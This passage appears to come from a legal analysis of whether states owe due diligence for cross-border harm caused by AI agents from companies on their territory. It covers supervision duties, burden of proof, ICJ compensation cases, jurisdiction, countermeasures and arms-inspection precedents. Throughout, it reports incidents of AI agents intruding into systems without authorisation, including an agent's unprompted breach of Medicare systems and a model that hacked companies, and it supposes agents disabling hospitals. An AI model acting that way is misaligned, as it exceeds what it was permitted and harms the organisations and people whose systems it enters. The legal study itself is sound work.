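Okwori argues that a state cannot properly prevent cross-border cyber harm unless it monitors networks and infrastructure on its territory. Requiring such monitoring would go beyond the 2021 reading of the norm. A government that waits for a complaint may learn of an attack only after it has succeeded, and if its duty depends on what it knows, it has a reason not to look. Okwori acknowledges that monitoring raises problems of privacy and state capacity, but leaves them for another occasion.

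Those problems are serious if the duty covers all internet traffic. Few poor countries could carry it out, and it would give authoritarian governments an excuse for mass surveillance. A duty to monitor frontier developers would be much easier to defend, because there are few of them and they already keep records of what their agents do. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion by reviewing billions of its own agent runs. A government could require regular reviews of this kind and ask for the results, without reading anyone's private messages itself. The privacy problem would remain for public products, whose records contain customers' conversations, but the Medicare agent was an internal research system.

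A narrower duty would also fit the older law better. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, observes that due diligence has long depended on the vigilance expected of a good government, not just on actual notice. He adds that a state should know more as technology improves. On that view, a government able to check its AI companies' records could not use its decision not to check them as a defence.

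### The International Law Commission's new project

Oyarzábal made these remarks as a member of the International Law Commission, which is now trying to clarify due diligence across all of international law. It took up the topic in 2025 and appointed Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand lawyer, as special rapporteur. Her first report is mostly preparatory. According to the Commission's *Due diligence in international law*, it reviews the history since the late nineteenth century, the Commission's own earlier work and the possible forms of a final text. The Commission's *Seventy-seventh Session (2026) Daily Bulletin* (2026) records that members debated the report from 30 June and that Ridings summed up on 7 July.

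The hardest problem is whether due diligence is a separate duty or a standard attached to other duties. If it is a separate duty, an injured state could simply argue that the host state was careless about activities that violated the injured state's rights. If it is only a standard, the injured state must first identify another obligation, such as the no-harm rule, and then use due diligence to show that the host state breached it. Ridings's report leaves the question open, and Oyarzábal agreed that it was too early to decide.

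He suggested separating three ideas that courts often conflate. The no-harm rule would be the general foundation. The prevention principle would apply it to the environment, with a threshold of significant harm and a requirement to assess impacts. Due diligence would be the standard for judging whether a state had complied with that principle. This arrangement could be difficult to apply to AI, because the requirement to assess impacts would belong to environmental law. An injured state would then need another basis for arguing that the host state should have assessed a powerful model before its developer ran it.

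Oyarzábal also warned against using environmental law as a template for other fields. It has the most detailed practice, but some of its rules may not work elsewhere. The International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, abandoned its own study of due diligence because it could not find a workable method for comparing fields. Several states had argued in the climate proceedings for a broader duty that would cover more than environmental harm and apply even when the harm was not significant. Such a duty would help a country that, like Australia, complained of a minor intrusion.

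Neither the Commission's outline of Ridings's report nor Oyarzábal's statement mentions AI, but CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* describes a report by the United Nations human rights office on what states should do to prevent, assess and remedy the risks of AI, from design to operation. The report especially emphasizes high-risk uses by public authorities and the military. It may help establish what a reasonable government does. But it concerns human rights, so the dispute over how far states' human rights duties extend abroad would affect many cross-border claims based on it.

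### The United States as host state

If a tribunal applied the general standard to the United States, capacity would be the easiest element to prove. The country is rich, it has experienced regulators, and many of the most capable models come from companies under its jurisdiction.

The American government learned much more about the risk between June and October 2026. Before then, the danger was known mainly from developers' tests and warnings. EJIL: Talk! lists the attack on Hugging Face, the takeover of the German website, and a series of incidents at Anthropic. By September, Anthropic had acknowledged that one of its models had hacked three companies, and had then reported a fourth incident. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) counted 19 published cases of misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents. After these disclosures, American officials could hardly say that an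 unprompted intrusion abroad was unforeseeable.

Officials did have one formal source of information in June. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Under the 2001 Articles, an organ of a constituent state counts as an organ of the federal country. A tribunal could therefore treat a warning to California as a warning to the United States, even if nobody passed it on to Washington.

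SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but it defines these narrowly. The definition covers loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The Medicare intrusion probably did not qualify, and an accident that did $900 million of damage to a foreign port but injured nobody might not either.

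Two more state laws take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits could fill an important gap, because a government that relies on companies' reports learns only what the companies notice and choose to disclose.

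The US federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

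These measures are a start on the national system that the International Court of Justice described, but their enforcement is weak. Companies can break their voluntary promises without breaking the law. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers, and a much smaller share for the largest. California lets each developer write the safety framework that it must follow. The United States could answer that countries may choose their own means, and that few others have done more. An injured state might point to the European Union, which already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

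Australia would probably lose a claim against the United States on the facts of June 2026. The harm was slight, the American government had no specific warning, and the United States does not accept a binding duty of due diligence in cyberspace. A claim would be much stronger if an American AI agent shut down a foreign hospital in December 2026. The harm would be physical, the danger would be familiar, and the United States would have to explain why it still relied so heavily on voluntary controls.

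### The delay in telling Australia

OpenAI told Australia about the intrusion 84 days after it happened and 29 days after its own security team recorded it. That was too long by any ordinary standard of courtesy, but general international law places the duty to notify on states, not companies. The United States would be in breach only if it owed Australia a warning and failed to give one.

International law recognises a duty to warn other states in some emergencies. In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it knew of a minefield in its waters and did not warn approaching British warships, two of which struck mines. Article 17 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention requires a state to notify others of an emergency "without delay". The Soviet Union did not announce the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 for more than two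 days. Within five months of the disaster, states adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents.

None of these clearly covers the Medicare breach. The convention applies only to nuclear accidents, and the articles on prevention only to physical consequences. The duty to notify in the climate opinion concerns planned activities and their risks, so it would matter before a company deployed an agent, not after an intrusion had ended. *Corfu Channel* is the most useful precedent because the duty to warn there did not depend on a treaty, but that duty arises only if the state knows of the danger. If the American government learned of the intrusion no earlier than Australia did, it had no warning to pass on.

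Australia would do better to argue that the United States should have had a system for finding out. If California's 15-day deadline had applied to this incident from 12 August, when OpenAI's team had recorded it, a report would have been due by 27 August, and New York's 72-hour deadline would have expired on 15 August. But both reports would have gone to American officials, and SB 53 has no procedure for warning a foreign government. A rule requiring developers to report foreign intrusions, and an agency to forward the reports to the affected country, would impose little burden. The United States will find it harder to defend not having such a rule after 2026 than it did before.

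### Misuse by outsiders

When criminals misuse a model, several host states may have owed care at different times. Suppose a group in country E downloads an open-weight model that a company in country A released. The group removes the model's safeguards, runs it on rented servers in country F, and uses it to shut down hospitals in country D.

D will probably trace the attack to F's servers first. F may have known nothing about the attack, and on the 2021 reading of the norm it did not have to monitor its networks. But if D sends F a credible warning on Monday and F could have had the servers disconnected within hours, F will have difficulty explaining why the attack was still running on Thursday. F's conduct before the warning would matter only if F had a duty to monitor, or if the attackers were using a hosting company already notorious for serving criminals. A reasonable measure might be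 to require hosting companies to verify their customers' identities, as the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 for foreign customers of cloud services.

E has the most ongoing power over the attackers, because it can arrest them and seize their equipment. Its responsibility depends on what its police knew and whether they acted. If the group had attacked other countries for months and E had ignored those countries' requests for help, D would have a strong claim. If E were a poor country with few cyber investigators, a tribunal would expect less of it, but E would still have to do what it could, including accepting reasonable offers of help.

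A had its best chance to prevent the harm before the release. Once other people have copies of a model, A can warn other states and help them investigate, but it cannot recall the copies. Judging A only by what it could do during the attack would therefore excuse it almost completely. It would be better to judge A by what it required of the developer before release, including tests of what the model could do with its safeguards removed. If those tests showed that the model could disable hospitals and A still allowed the release, D would have a good argument that A had been careless. A government that required no tests would know less, but its ignorance would be a weak defence, because under the Court's climate opinion a state must look for the information it needs to judge a risk.

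## Whether an injured state could prove its claim and be paid

Even if the law supports an injured state's claim, the state still has to prove it, find a court that can hear it and collect the money. Sceptics doubt that it could do so against a great power. Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, two American law professors, argued in a 2005 book that states comply with international law mostly when it suits their interests. On that view, a claim over AI would fail at every stage. A company in the host state holds the records needed to prove it, no international court can hear it unless the host state agrees, and nobody can make the United States or China pay. A government that knows this would not supervise its AI companies any more closely to avoid such claims.

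The sceptics are largely right about courts and payment, but they underestimate how much the International Court of Justice (ICJ) has helped claimants with proof.

### Proof when the other side holds the records

A party must generally prove the facts it alleges. In *Armed activities* (2022), a judgment on what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo for its part in the Congo war, the ICJ explained that it can apply this rule flexibly when the other side is better placed to establish the facts. But the Court will not presume that missing evidence would have helped the claimant.

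*Corfu Channel* shows how much a claimant can prove without the other side's records. Forty-five British sailors died when two destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, and Britain could not prove who had laid them. According to the ICJ's summary, *Corfu Channel Case*, the presence of the mines did not shift the burden of proof to Albania. But because a state's exclusive control of its territory can make direct proof impossible for a victim, the Court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact".

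The judges inferred from two sets of facts that Albania had known about the mines. First, Albania had been guarding its waters closely and had fired towards British cruisers in May, yet after the explosions it protested only about the British fleet and never about the minelaying. Second, the minelayers would have needed at least two hours and would at one point have been only 500 metres from the shore. Naval experts who visited the site reported that lookouts with binoculars must have seen them. The Court rejected Britain's more serious allegation, that Albania had arranged the minelaying with Yugoslavia, because such a charge required more certainty. *Corfu Channel Case*, an editorial comment on the judgment, argued that allowing these inferences had shifted the burden of proof in practice.

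A state harmed by a foreign AI agent would need evidence of what the agent did, what the host government knew and what it failed to do. Evidence of the government's failure to act is the easiest to find, because laws and regulations are public. The victim's servers may record the commands the agent ran, but they won't show what instructions it had, whether it had behaved this way before, or where it sent the data it copied. The developer holds those records, along with the test results and the exact version of the model. Australia, for example, relies partly on OpenAI's statement that the Medicare agent reached no patient records.

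In *Corfu Channel*, the Court relaxed the rules of proof because foreigners could not investigate in Albania. Australian investigators similarly cannot walk into an American data centre. The comparison is imperfect because the American government does not hold these records either, but it can compel a company to produce its logs. If it refused to use that power, a tribunal would have good reason to let Australia rely on circumstantial evidence.

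Proving what the host government knew would be harder, because an AI agent's actions, unlike a ship's, can't be seen from shore. A tribunal might infer knowledge from an incident report that the company had filed, or from a government test in which the same model had broken into servers. Without such facts, it would have little basis for an inference. If the developer had kept no logs, the claim could fail, because the Court has refused to presume what missing evidence would have shown. A law requiring developers to keep their agents' logs for several years would probably help injured states more than any new rule on the burden of proof.

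The judges reversed the burden of proof for one region of the Congo, the district of Ituri. Because Uganda had occupied Ituri, it had to prove that a given injury there was not caused by its failures as an occupying power. In a separate opinion published by the ICJ (2022), Judge Abdulqawi Yusuf called this a "radical reversal of the burden of proof". The judges tied the reversal to the special duties of an occupier and kept the ordinary burden for the rest of the Congo. An injured state could argue that the United States controls California more completely than Uganda ever controlled Ituri, but it would still have to explain why the reversal should apply outside an occupation.

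The ICJ prefers records made at the time by people with direct knowledge, is wary of material prepared for the case, and pays particular attention to admissions against a state's own interest. An agent's logs are the kind of record it prefers. OpenAI does not represent the United States, so its public apology, though it looks like an admission, is not one by the state.

An injured state might consider breaking into the developer's servers to copy the logs. Britain did something similar in November 1946, when its navy swept the Corfu Channel for mines against Albania's express wishes, partly to secure the mines before anyone could remove them. The Court held unanimously that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, although it treated Albania's conduct as an extenuating circumstance. It ordered Britain to pay nothing for the violation and still relied on the mines as evidence.

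### From the breach to the damage

The ICJ can find a breach without proof of damage, but it awards compensation only when the link from the breach to the injury is "sufficiently direct and certain". In most AI claims, the wrongful act would be the host government's failure to supervise a company. The claimant would therefore have to show that proper supervision would have prevented the damage, which is much harder than showing that the AI agent caused it.

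In 2007 the Court awarded Bosnia no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent genocide, because Bosnia could not show with sufficient certainty that Serbian efforts would have stopped the massacre at Srebrenica. Uganda later relied on this ruling, but the Court refused to extend it to an occupied territory. It noted that the 2007 judgment dealt only with the Genocide Convention's duty of prevention, and that the causal link required may vary with the rule broken and the nature of the injury. A claimant in an AI case could therefore ask for a more lenient test, but no court has held that one would apply.

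The 2025 climate opinion concerned harm to which every country had contributed. In the text published by the United Nations, the judges rejected both the argument that causation could not be proved in such a case and the argument that courts should presume it. Under their two-step approach, a court first asks whether climate change caused the event, which science can often answer. It then decides, case by case, how much of the damage is due to a particular state. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, suggests that a claimant who can prove only a core causal link should probably expect a declaration that the other state broke the law, or an inexact lump sum.

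In an AI case, the injured state would have to show first that a system from the host state caused the damage, and second that the host state's carelessness was to blame. The first step could be harder than in a climate case, especially if a third party had modified an open-weight model. The second should usually be easier, because the damage would have a handful of contributors instead of nearly 200.

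Host states would probably argue that someone else's conduct broke the causal chain. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, considers this argument for states that use AI in their own cyber operations. He thinks well-known forms of interference, such as corrupting a model's training data, are foreseeable and do not break the chain, although a highly sophisticated or unprecedented attack might. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that under American negligence law, developers should not escape liability merely because the path from their system to the harm was obscure. Neither proposition is an established rule for claims between states, but a tribunal could easily reach both by applying the test of a sufficiently direct link.

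Suppose an AI agent breaks into the land registry of country D and does $100 million of damage. Its developer, in country A, never tested whether the agent would enter servers without permission. A company in country B used the agent to collect property prices, put no limits on it and ignored two alerts. The registry had left a known software flaw unrepaired for five months. Neither A nor B had any relevant regulation, and a tribunal has found that both failed to exercise due diligence.

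When D brings a claim against A, the tribunal first asks whether a required test would have revealed the problem. If the agent attempts a break-in on one run in three, almost any test would have caught it, and the link between A's failure and the harm is fairly certain. If it does so on one run in a million, a test of 1,000 runs would have had about a 0.1% chance of catching it, and D would probably get a declaration of breach but no compensation.

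If the first answer favours D, A might blame the company in B. This argument should fail, because a developer can expect some customers to be careless. The registry's own negligence does count against D's claim under Article 39 of the 2001 Articles. If a tribunal made a 20% reduction for that negligence, the claim would fall to $80 million.

The tribunal must then decide whether A owes the full amount. In *Corfu Channel*, Albania owed full compensation even though someone else had laid the mines. In other cases, courts should divide responsibility among those who contributed to the harm. *Armed Activities* allows both approaches but gives no clear rule for choosing between them. If the tribunal divided the damage 60 to 40 between A and B, A would owe $48 million, and D would have to bring a second claim against B for the other $32 million.

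### What courts have awarded

International courts have awarded claimants much less than they asked for in two recent cases. In the first, Nicaragua had occupied Costa Rican wetland near the San Juan River, dug channels there and removed close to 300 trees. The ICJ's *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2018) records that Costa Rica claimed about $6.7 million and that Nicaragua conceded no more than $188,504. They disagreed most about the environmental damage. Costa Rica valued everything the wetland provided over 50 years, from timber to clean air, at almost $2.9 million. Nicaragua calculated that protecting a similar area until this one recovered would cost less than $35,000.

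The judges made their own overall assessment instead of adopting either method. According to JURIST's *UN court* (2018), they awarded $120,000 for the environmental loss and $236,032 for Costa Rica's expenses. With restoration costs and interest, the total came to $378,890.59, under 6% of the claim.

The Court's rulings on expenses could limit what a state recovers for a cyber intrusion. The Court refused to compensate Costa Rica for the regular salaries of officials who had monitored the area, because Costa Rica would have paid them anyway. It also rejected invoices for satellite images that did not show which area the images covered. Much of Australia's cost after the Medicare breach was presumably public servants' time, so to recover anything substantial, Australia would need invoices from outside investigators or records of extra staff.

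The second case was far larger. *The International Court of Justice's 2022 reparations judgment in DRC v. Uganda* reports that the Congo claimed almost $13.5 billion and the court awarded it $325 million, less than 3% of the claim. Africanews' *Uganda pays DRC $65m in first installment of war reparations* (2022) breaks the award down into $225 million for loss of life, $40 million for property and $60 million for natural resources.

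The Congo's estimate of the dead shows why its claim shrank. Its lawyers took a survey figure of about four million excess deaths, divided it by ten out of caution, and multiplied by 0.45 because they considered Uganda responsible for 45% of the harm. This gave an estimate of 180,000 civilian deaths. The judges found no basis in law or fact for the 45%, but they did not require the Congo to name every victim. If a wrongful act clearly caused serious injury but the evidence does not allow a precise figure, the Court may exceptionally award a "global sum" within the range the evidence suggests, though this usually means a lower award.

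The same approach could help a country whose hospitals all failed at once during an AI incident, because it could not easily prove how each patient died. It would help much less with wider economic losses. JURIST's *ICJ rules Uganda owes DRC $325M in resource conflict reparations* (2022) reports that the Congo's claim of about $5 billion for damage to its economy failed completely for lack of a causal link. International compensation is also never punitive, so a state harmed by a small AI accident could not recover damages for the catastrophe that might have happened, although some American scholars propose allowing this in domestic courts.

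The International Law Commission is trying to make the law of compensation more precise. It took up the topic in 2025 and appointed the Latvian lawyer Mārtiņš Paparinskis as special rapporteur (International Law Commission, *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts*). His proposal for the project, also titled *Compensation for the damage caused by internationally wrongful acts* (Paparinskis 2024), started from the traditional principle that compensation should match the value of restoring what was lost. His first report followed in March 2026.

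The debate on that report showed that much is unsettled. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Compensation*, Oyarzábal (2026) argued that the rules should depend on which obligation a state has broken, because investment tribunals, human rights courts and the ICJ describe causation differently and value losses by different methods. He was also concerned about interest. In one investment case against Costa Rica, the government took property worth $4.15 million at the time, and the award 22 years later was about $16 million.

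Oyarzábal supported Paparinskis's proposal for a safeguard against crippling compensation. The safeguard could matter a great deal for AI, since a serious accident might cost more than a small host state could pay. It would make it easier for such a state to accept responsibility, but victims of the accident would bear any loss the state did not compensate. Oyarzábal also wanted the Commission to clarify when a state that successfully pleads a defence such as necessity must still pay for the damage.

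### Finding a court

The ICJ can decide a dispute only between states that have consented. A state can consent by making a general declaration in advance, by joining a treaty that sends disputes to the Court, or by agreeing to submit a particular case. Albania and Britain agreed to submit the Corfu Channel case in 1948, on the same day that the Court rejected Albania's objection to its jurisdiction.

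Australia has made a general declaration, but a declaration works only against a state that has made one too. The United States withdrew its declaration in the 1980s, and China and Russia do not have one. A treaty on AI could give the Court jurisdiction, but the Council of Europe's convention leaves disputes to negotiation or other means the parties choose. So Australia could not take the United States to the ICJ over the Medicare breach without US consent. It could not normally sue the American government in an Australian court either, because of state immunity. If the victim had been a private hospital, the Australian government would usually also have had to wait for the hospital to try the American courts first.

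A claim can also fail because a state is absent from the case, a problem that first arose from the Corfu dispute. When Albania did not pay, Britain sought to take some Albanian gold that German forces had looted from Rome in 1943. Italy claimed the same gold. In the *Monetary Gold* case of 1954, the ICJ declined to decide, because it would first have had to rule on whether Albania had wronged Italy, and Albania had not consented. Foster notes that the same principle could obstruct claims over climate change.

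The Court's inability to rule on an absent state's conduct need not prevent every claim involving several host states. In the land registry example, the Court could judge A's supervision of its developer without ruling on B's conduct. But if D accused A of knowingly helping B to commit a wrong, the Court would first have to find B in breach, and it could not do so if B did not take part in the case.

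An advisory opinion does not require states' consent. Vanuatu led the campaign that persuaded the General Assembly to request one on climate change, and no large emitter could veto the request. States worried about AI could do the same. The opinion would clarify what host states owe, perhaps including whether due diligence applies online, but it would not bind anyone or award compensation.

### What happened after the judgments

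In December 1949, the ICJ ordered Albania to pay Britain £843,947. Albania refused, and the debt was still unpaid when its communist government fell. In 1992, the two countries agreed that Albania would pay $2 million and that Britain would approve the return of about 1.6 tonnes of gold to Albania. Albania paid in 1996, almost 50 years after the explosions that led to the claim. The $2 million was less than the original award's dollar value in 1949, even before interest. The gold was worth nearly ten times the settlement, so the prospect of recovering it probably did more than the judgment to persuade Albania to pay.

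The United States paid nothing after *Nicaragua v. United States*. It had stopped taking part in the case in 1985, after the Court ruled that it could hear the case. In June 1986, the Court ordered the United States to stop its unlawful acts and make reparation. The United Nations Charter lets a state ask the Security Council to enforce an ICJ judgment. Nicaragua did, but the United States vetoed the resolution in October. The General Assembly then called for full and immediate compliance, without effect. In 1990, Nicaraguans elected a government that the United States supported and was ready to give aid. The new government dropped the case the following year, before the Court had fixed any compensation.

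No state even brought a claim over the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, although the fallout led governments across Europe to destroy food and compensate farmers. Britain restricted the movement and sale of sheep on some farms until 2012. Several governments, including Britain's, reserved the right to claim. They had several reasons to go no further:

- The Soviet Union had not joined either of the nuclear liability conventions then in existence, and it had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction.
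- It was unclear whether customary law required payment for an accident without proof of carelessness.
- Soviet officials maintained that many of the foreign precautions were unnecessary, so each government would have had to defend its own food bans.
- Countries with their own reactors did not want to create a precedent that their neighbours could use against them.

A state injured by an AI accident today would face the first three obstacles. The fourth applies mainly to countries that host AI companies. It may discourage Britain or France more than Australia from bringing a claim, and most countries have no frontier developers to protect. Governments also wanted Soviet help with the new conventions on nuclear accidents, just as many would now want American cooperation on AI security.

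The record of payment is better when the sums are small or relations are improving. Nicaragua paid Costa Rica in full on 8 March 2018, weeks before the deadline, according to ESCR-Net, a human rights network. Uganda had to pay the Congo in five yearly instalments of $65 million, with 6% interest on late payments, according to an ICJ press release (2022). It made the first payment by September 2022, though it called the ruling "unfair and wrong". Africa Confidential's *Kampala pays war reparations to Kinshasa* describes the payment as a sign of improving diplomatic relations, so Uganda had political as well as legal reasons to pay.

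### Acting without a court

A state that cannot get a hearing may still act on its own. It can always take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as refusing to buy a company's products or expelling diplomats. Australia could exclude OpenAI from government contracts without having to justify the decision under the law of state responsibility, though trade agreements might limit how it did so.

Countermeasures go further, because they break an obligation owed to the other state. Suppose an agent run by a company in country A is disabling hospitals in country D, and A's government refuses to intervene. D might stop honouring a treaty on data sharing until A acts. Under the 2001 Articles, D must first call on A to comply, announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate, although it can take urgent steps to preserve its rights. The measure must be proportionate to the injury and reversible as far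 as possible. It must aim to make A comply, not to punish A, and may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

D could also consider a cyber operation to shut down the agent's servers in A. This might qualify as a countermeasure if it did no lasting damage, but only if A had broken an obligation. If a tribunal later decides that A owed no duty of due diligence in cyberspace, as the United States would argue, D itself will have committed a wrongful act. The same would be true if D had misidentified the country where the agent was running.

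A plea of necessity does not require any wrong by A, so it better suits a runaway system that A's government is trying and failing to stop. In March 1967, British aircraft bombed the wreck of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker aground outside British territorial waters, to burn the oil still on board. The International Law Commission later cited the episode as an example of necessity and noted that nobody had protested. Shutting down a few servers to save patients seems comparable. But D would have to show that it had no other way to protect them, which would be difficult if A or the developer could have stopped the agent within hours of being asked. D also could not rely on necessity if it had contributed to the emergency, so the unrepaired flaw in the land registry might count against a victim here too. And if the servers also ran A's own hospitals, D would be damaging an essential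 interest of A's to protect its own.

Only self-defence could justify force, and it requires an armed attack. As Marques explains, several governments, including those of Australia and the United States, judge cyber operations mainly by their consequences. An operation that killed many patients could therefore be as serious as an attack with conventional weapons. It is less clear that an accident involving a private company's agent can be an armed attack. In 2005, in the first stage of the Congo's case, the ICJ rejected Uganda's argument that it had been defending itself against rebels based on Congolese territory, because the rebels' attacks were not attributable to the Congo. The United States and some other countries take a wider view, under which a state may use force against armed groups abroad if the local government is unwilling or unable to stop them. Another country could use the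 same doctrine against the United States to justify attacking an American data centre.

Even on the wider view, any force must be necessary and proportionate. D could hardly justify bombing a data centre if it could protect the hospitals by cutting its own network connections or disabling the agent remotely.

### What a finding of breach can still do

Supporters of state responsibility can accept most of this record and still argue that the law changes what governments do. A finding of breach, or the prospect of one, may affect settlements, national courts, insurance and diplomacy, though the evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

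Injured states have the best record of being paid through settlements. Iran brought a case at the ICJ in 1989 over the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down, and an American payment ended it before the Court had decided whether it had jurisdiction. Canada recovered about half of its claim against the Soviet Union for Cosmos 954 without a judgment. In both cases the payer was a great power, and a treaty gave the claimant a forum for its claim if talks failed, which Australia lacks.

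Results in national courts depend heavily on the country. The Dutch Supreme Court relied partly on the no-harm rule in 2019 when it ordered the Netherlands to cut greenhouse gas emissions faster. In 2004 the ICJ required the United States to review the cases of 51 Mexicans whom American states had sentenced to death without telling them of their right to consular help. Oklahoma's governor cited the judgment when he commuted one of the death sentences. Texas executed another of the men in 2008, after the US Supreme Court held that the judgment was not enforceable as domestic law. An ICJ ruling on AI might therefore influence sympathetic American officials, but it would not by itself bind American courts.

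Attributing a cyber attack to a state can determine whether the victim or its insurer bears large losses. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, which Western governments attributed to Russia, the drug company Merck fought its insurers for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied. Lloyd's of London has since required cyber policies to exclude certain state-backed attacks and to set out how the parties will decide who was responsible. But there is little evidence yet that a finding of careless supervision would affect what an AI developer pays for cover.

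For diplomacy, supporters often point to the climate opinion. Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025), published a week after the opinion, predicted that the opinion would give smaller countries leverage in negotiations and support lawsuits in national courts, but that the United States was unlikely to comply in the short term. It also warned that governments worried about legal risk might make less ambitious promises. The same could happen with AI if governments feared that every safety standard they published would become evidence against them.

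No government appears to have formally invoked another state's responsibility over the runaway AI agents of 2026. To invoke US responsibility, Australia would have to notify the United States of its claim, and could specify what conduct should stop and what reparation the United States should make. Albanese complained to the company instead. Australia has not lost the right to claim, because under the 2001 Articles a state loses it only by waiving the claim or by conduct that amounts to accepting that the claim has lapsed. But a customary duty to supervise AI will develop slowly if injured governments complain only to the companies.

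## Whether arms inspection has held states to their promises

Under the proposed AI treaties, inspectors would collect evidence before any harm occurred, so an injured state would not have to assemble a case afterwards. Inspectors have checked states' promises about nuclear weapons for more than half a century, and about chemical weapons since 1997. To judge how well this has worked, it helps to ask separately whether inspectors detected a breach, whether the state responsible faced any consequences, and whether it then kept its promise.

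### Iraq

IAEA inspectors visited Iraq regularly in the 1980s and reported no breach. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, says Iraq was "outwardly in full compliance" at the time. After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to disclose its nuclear weapons work and gave inspectors much wider powers. They found nuclear activities at thirty sites, according to another Washington Institute paper, though Iraq had declared nuclear material at only one.

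Inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme largely because their job was to check what Iraq declared. The IAEA wrote in 1992 that the press had speculated about secret work but that there was no hard information, and that national governments held what little else was known. This failure led to the Additional Protocol, which allowed wider inspections.

Iraq began to admit to its nuclear programme only when inspectors were already finding it. According to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, its foreign minister offered the United Nations an account of what he still called a "peaceful nuclear programme" on 7 July 1991, after two rounds of inspections. By early 1994, inspectors had removed the last of the weapons-usable uranium. Inspection eventually restored compliance, but Iraq was a defeated country under sanctions and faced a united Security Council, and few governments that break a treaty will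 be in such a weak position.

Inspection can reassure other states only if they are willing to believe the inspectors. The inspectors left Iraq in 1998 and returned in late 2002. By March 2003 they had found no evidence that Iraq had revived the programme since 1998, according to Baute's *Timeline IRAQ*. The United States and Britain invaded anyway, and American searches after the war confirmed the inspectors' finding.

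Inspectors also missed nuclear programmes in Libya and Syria. Libya gave up a secret nuclear weapons programme in December 2003 after talks with American and British officials. Syria's facility became public only after Israel bombed it in 2007, and the IAEA later judged that it was very likely a reactor. Neither country had an Additional Protocol in force, so these cases provide little evidence of how well the stronger rules work.

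### South Africa

South Africa broke no promise under the Non-Proliferation Treaty by building nuclear weapons, because it disarmed before it joined. *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, a training history from the American government laboratory PNNL, records that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and stopped work on a seventh. The country signed the treaty in 1991, but President F. W. de Klerk did not disclose the weapons until March 1993, according to Harvard's Belfer Center.

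The inspectors had to establish that South Africa was not hiding a weapon or the material for one. They used the enrichment plant's operating records to estimate how much weapons-grade uranium it could have produced, and compared this with what South Africa showed them. The work took three years and depended on a government that wanted to be believed and opened sites and records beyond what its safeguards agreement required.

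*Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons*, an article in the Nonproliferation Review, notes that only the nuclear dismantlement was subject to international verification. South Africa had ratified the ban on biological weapons in 1975 but developed them in the 1980s.

### North Korea

In North Korea, the inspectors detected the breach early. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. It told them it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but their samples indicated that it had done so several times and might have more than it had declared. The IAEA asked to inspect two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced it would leave the treaty.

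The consequences were mild at first. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council, but China opposed sanctions, and the Council only called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal. North Korea suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994, it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. North Korea kept to the freeze for the eight years that IAEA inspectors monitored it.

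The deal collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003, claiming that it owed only one more day's notice. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006 and five more by September 2017. The Security Council imposed heavy sanctions after the tests began, but North Korea still has the weapons. Other states had 14 years' warning before the first test, far more than they could expect if an inspector discovered an illegal AI training run.

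### Iran before the strikes

Iran's case has lasted longest and is still open. An exiled opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and sanctions followed when Iran refused to halt enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted strict limits and closer inspection, and the sanctions were suspended. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States left the deal in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year, and in 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. Inspection and sanctions relief together therefore kept Iran within agreed limits between 2015 and 2018, which sanctions alone had not done.

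On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). The IAEA's resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), lists undeclared nuclear material and activities at three places that had been part of a secret programme until the early 2000s. Iran had cleaned up sites and given explanations that the inspectors found technically implausible. The board found that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons, but it did not find that Iran was building a bomb. It put off reporting the matter to the Security Council.

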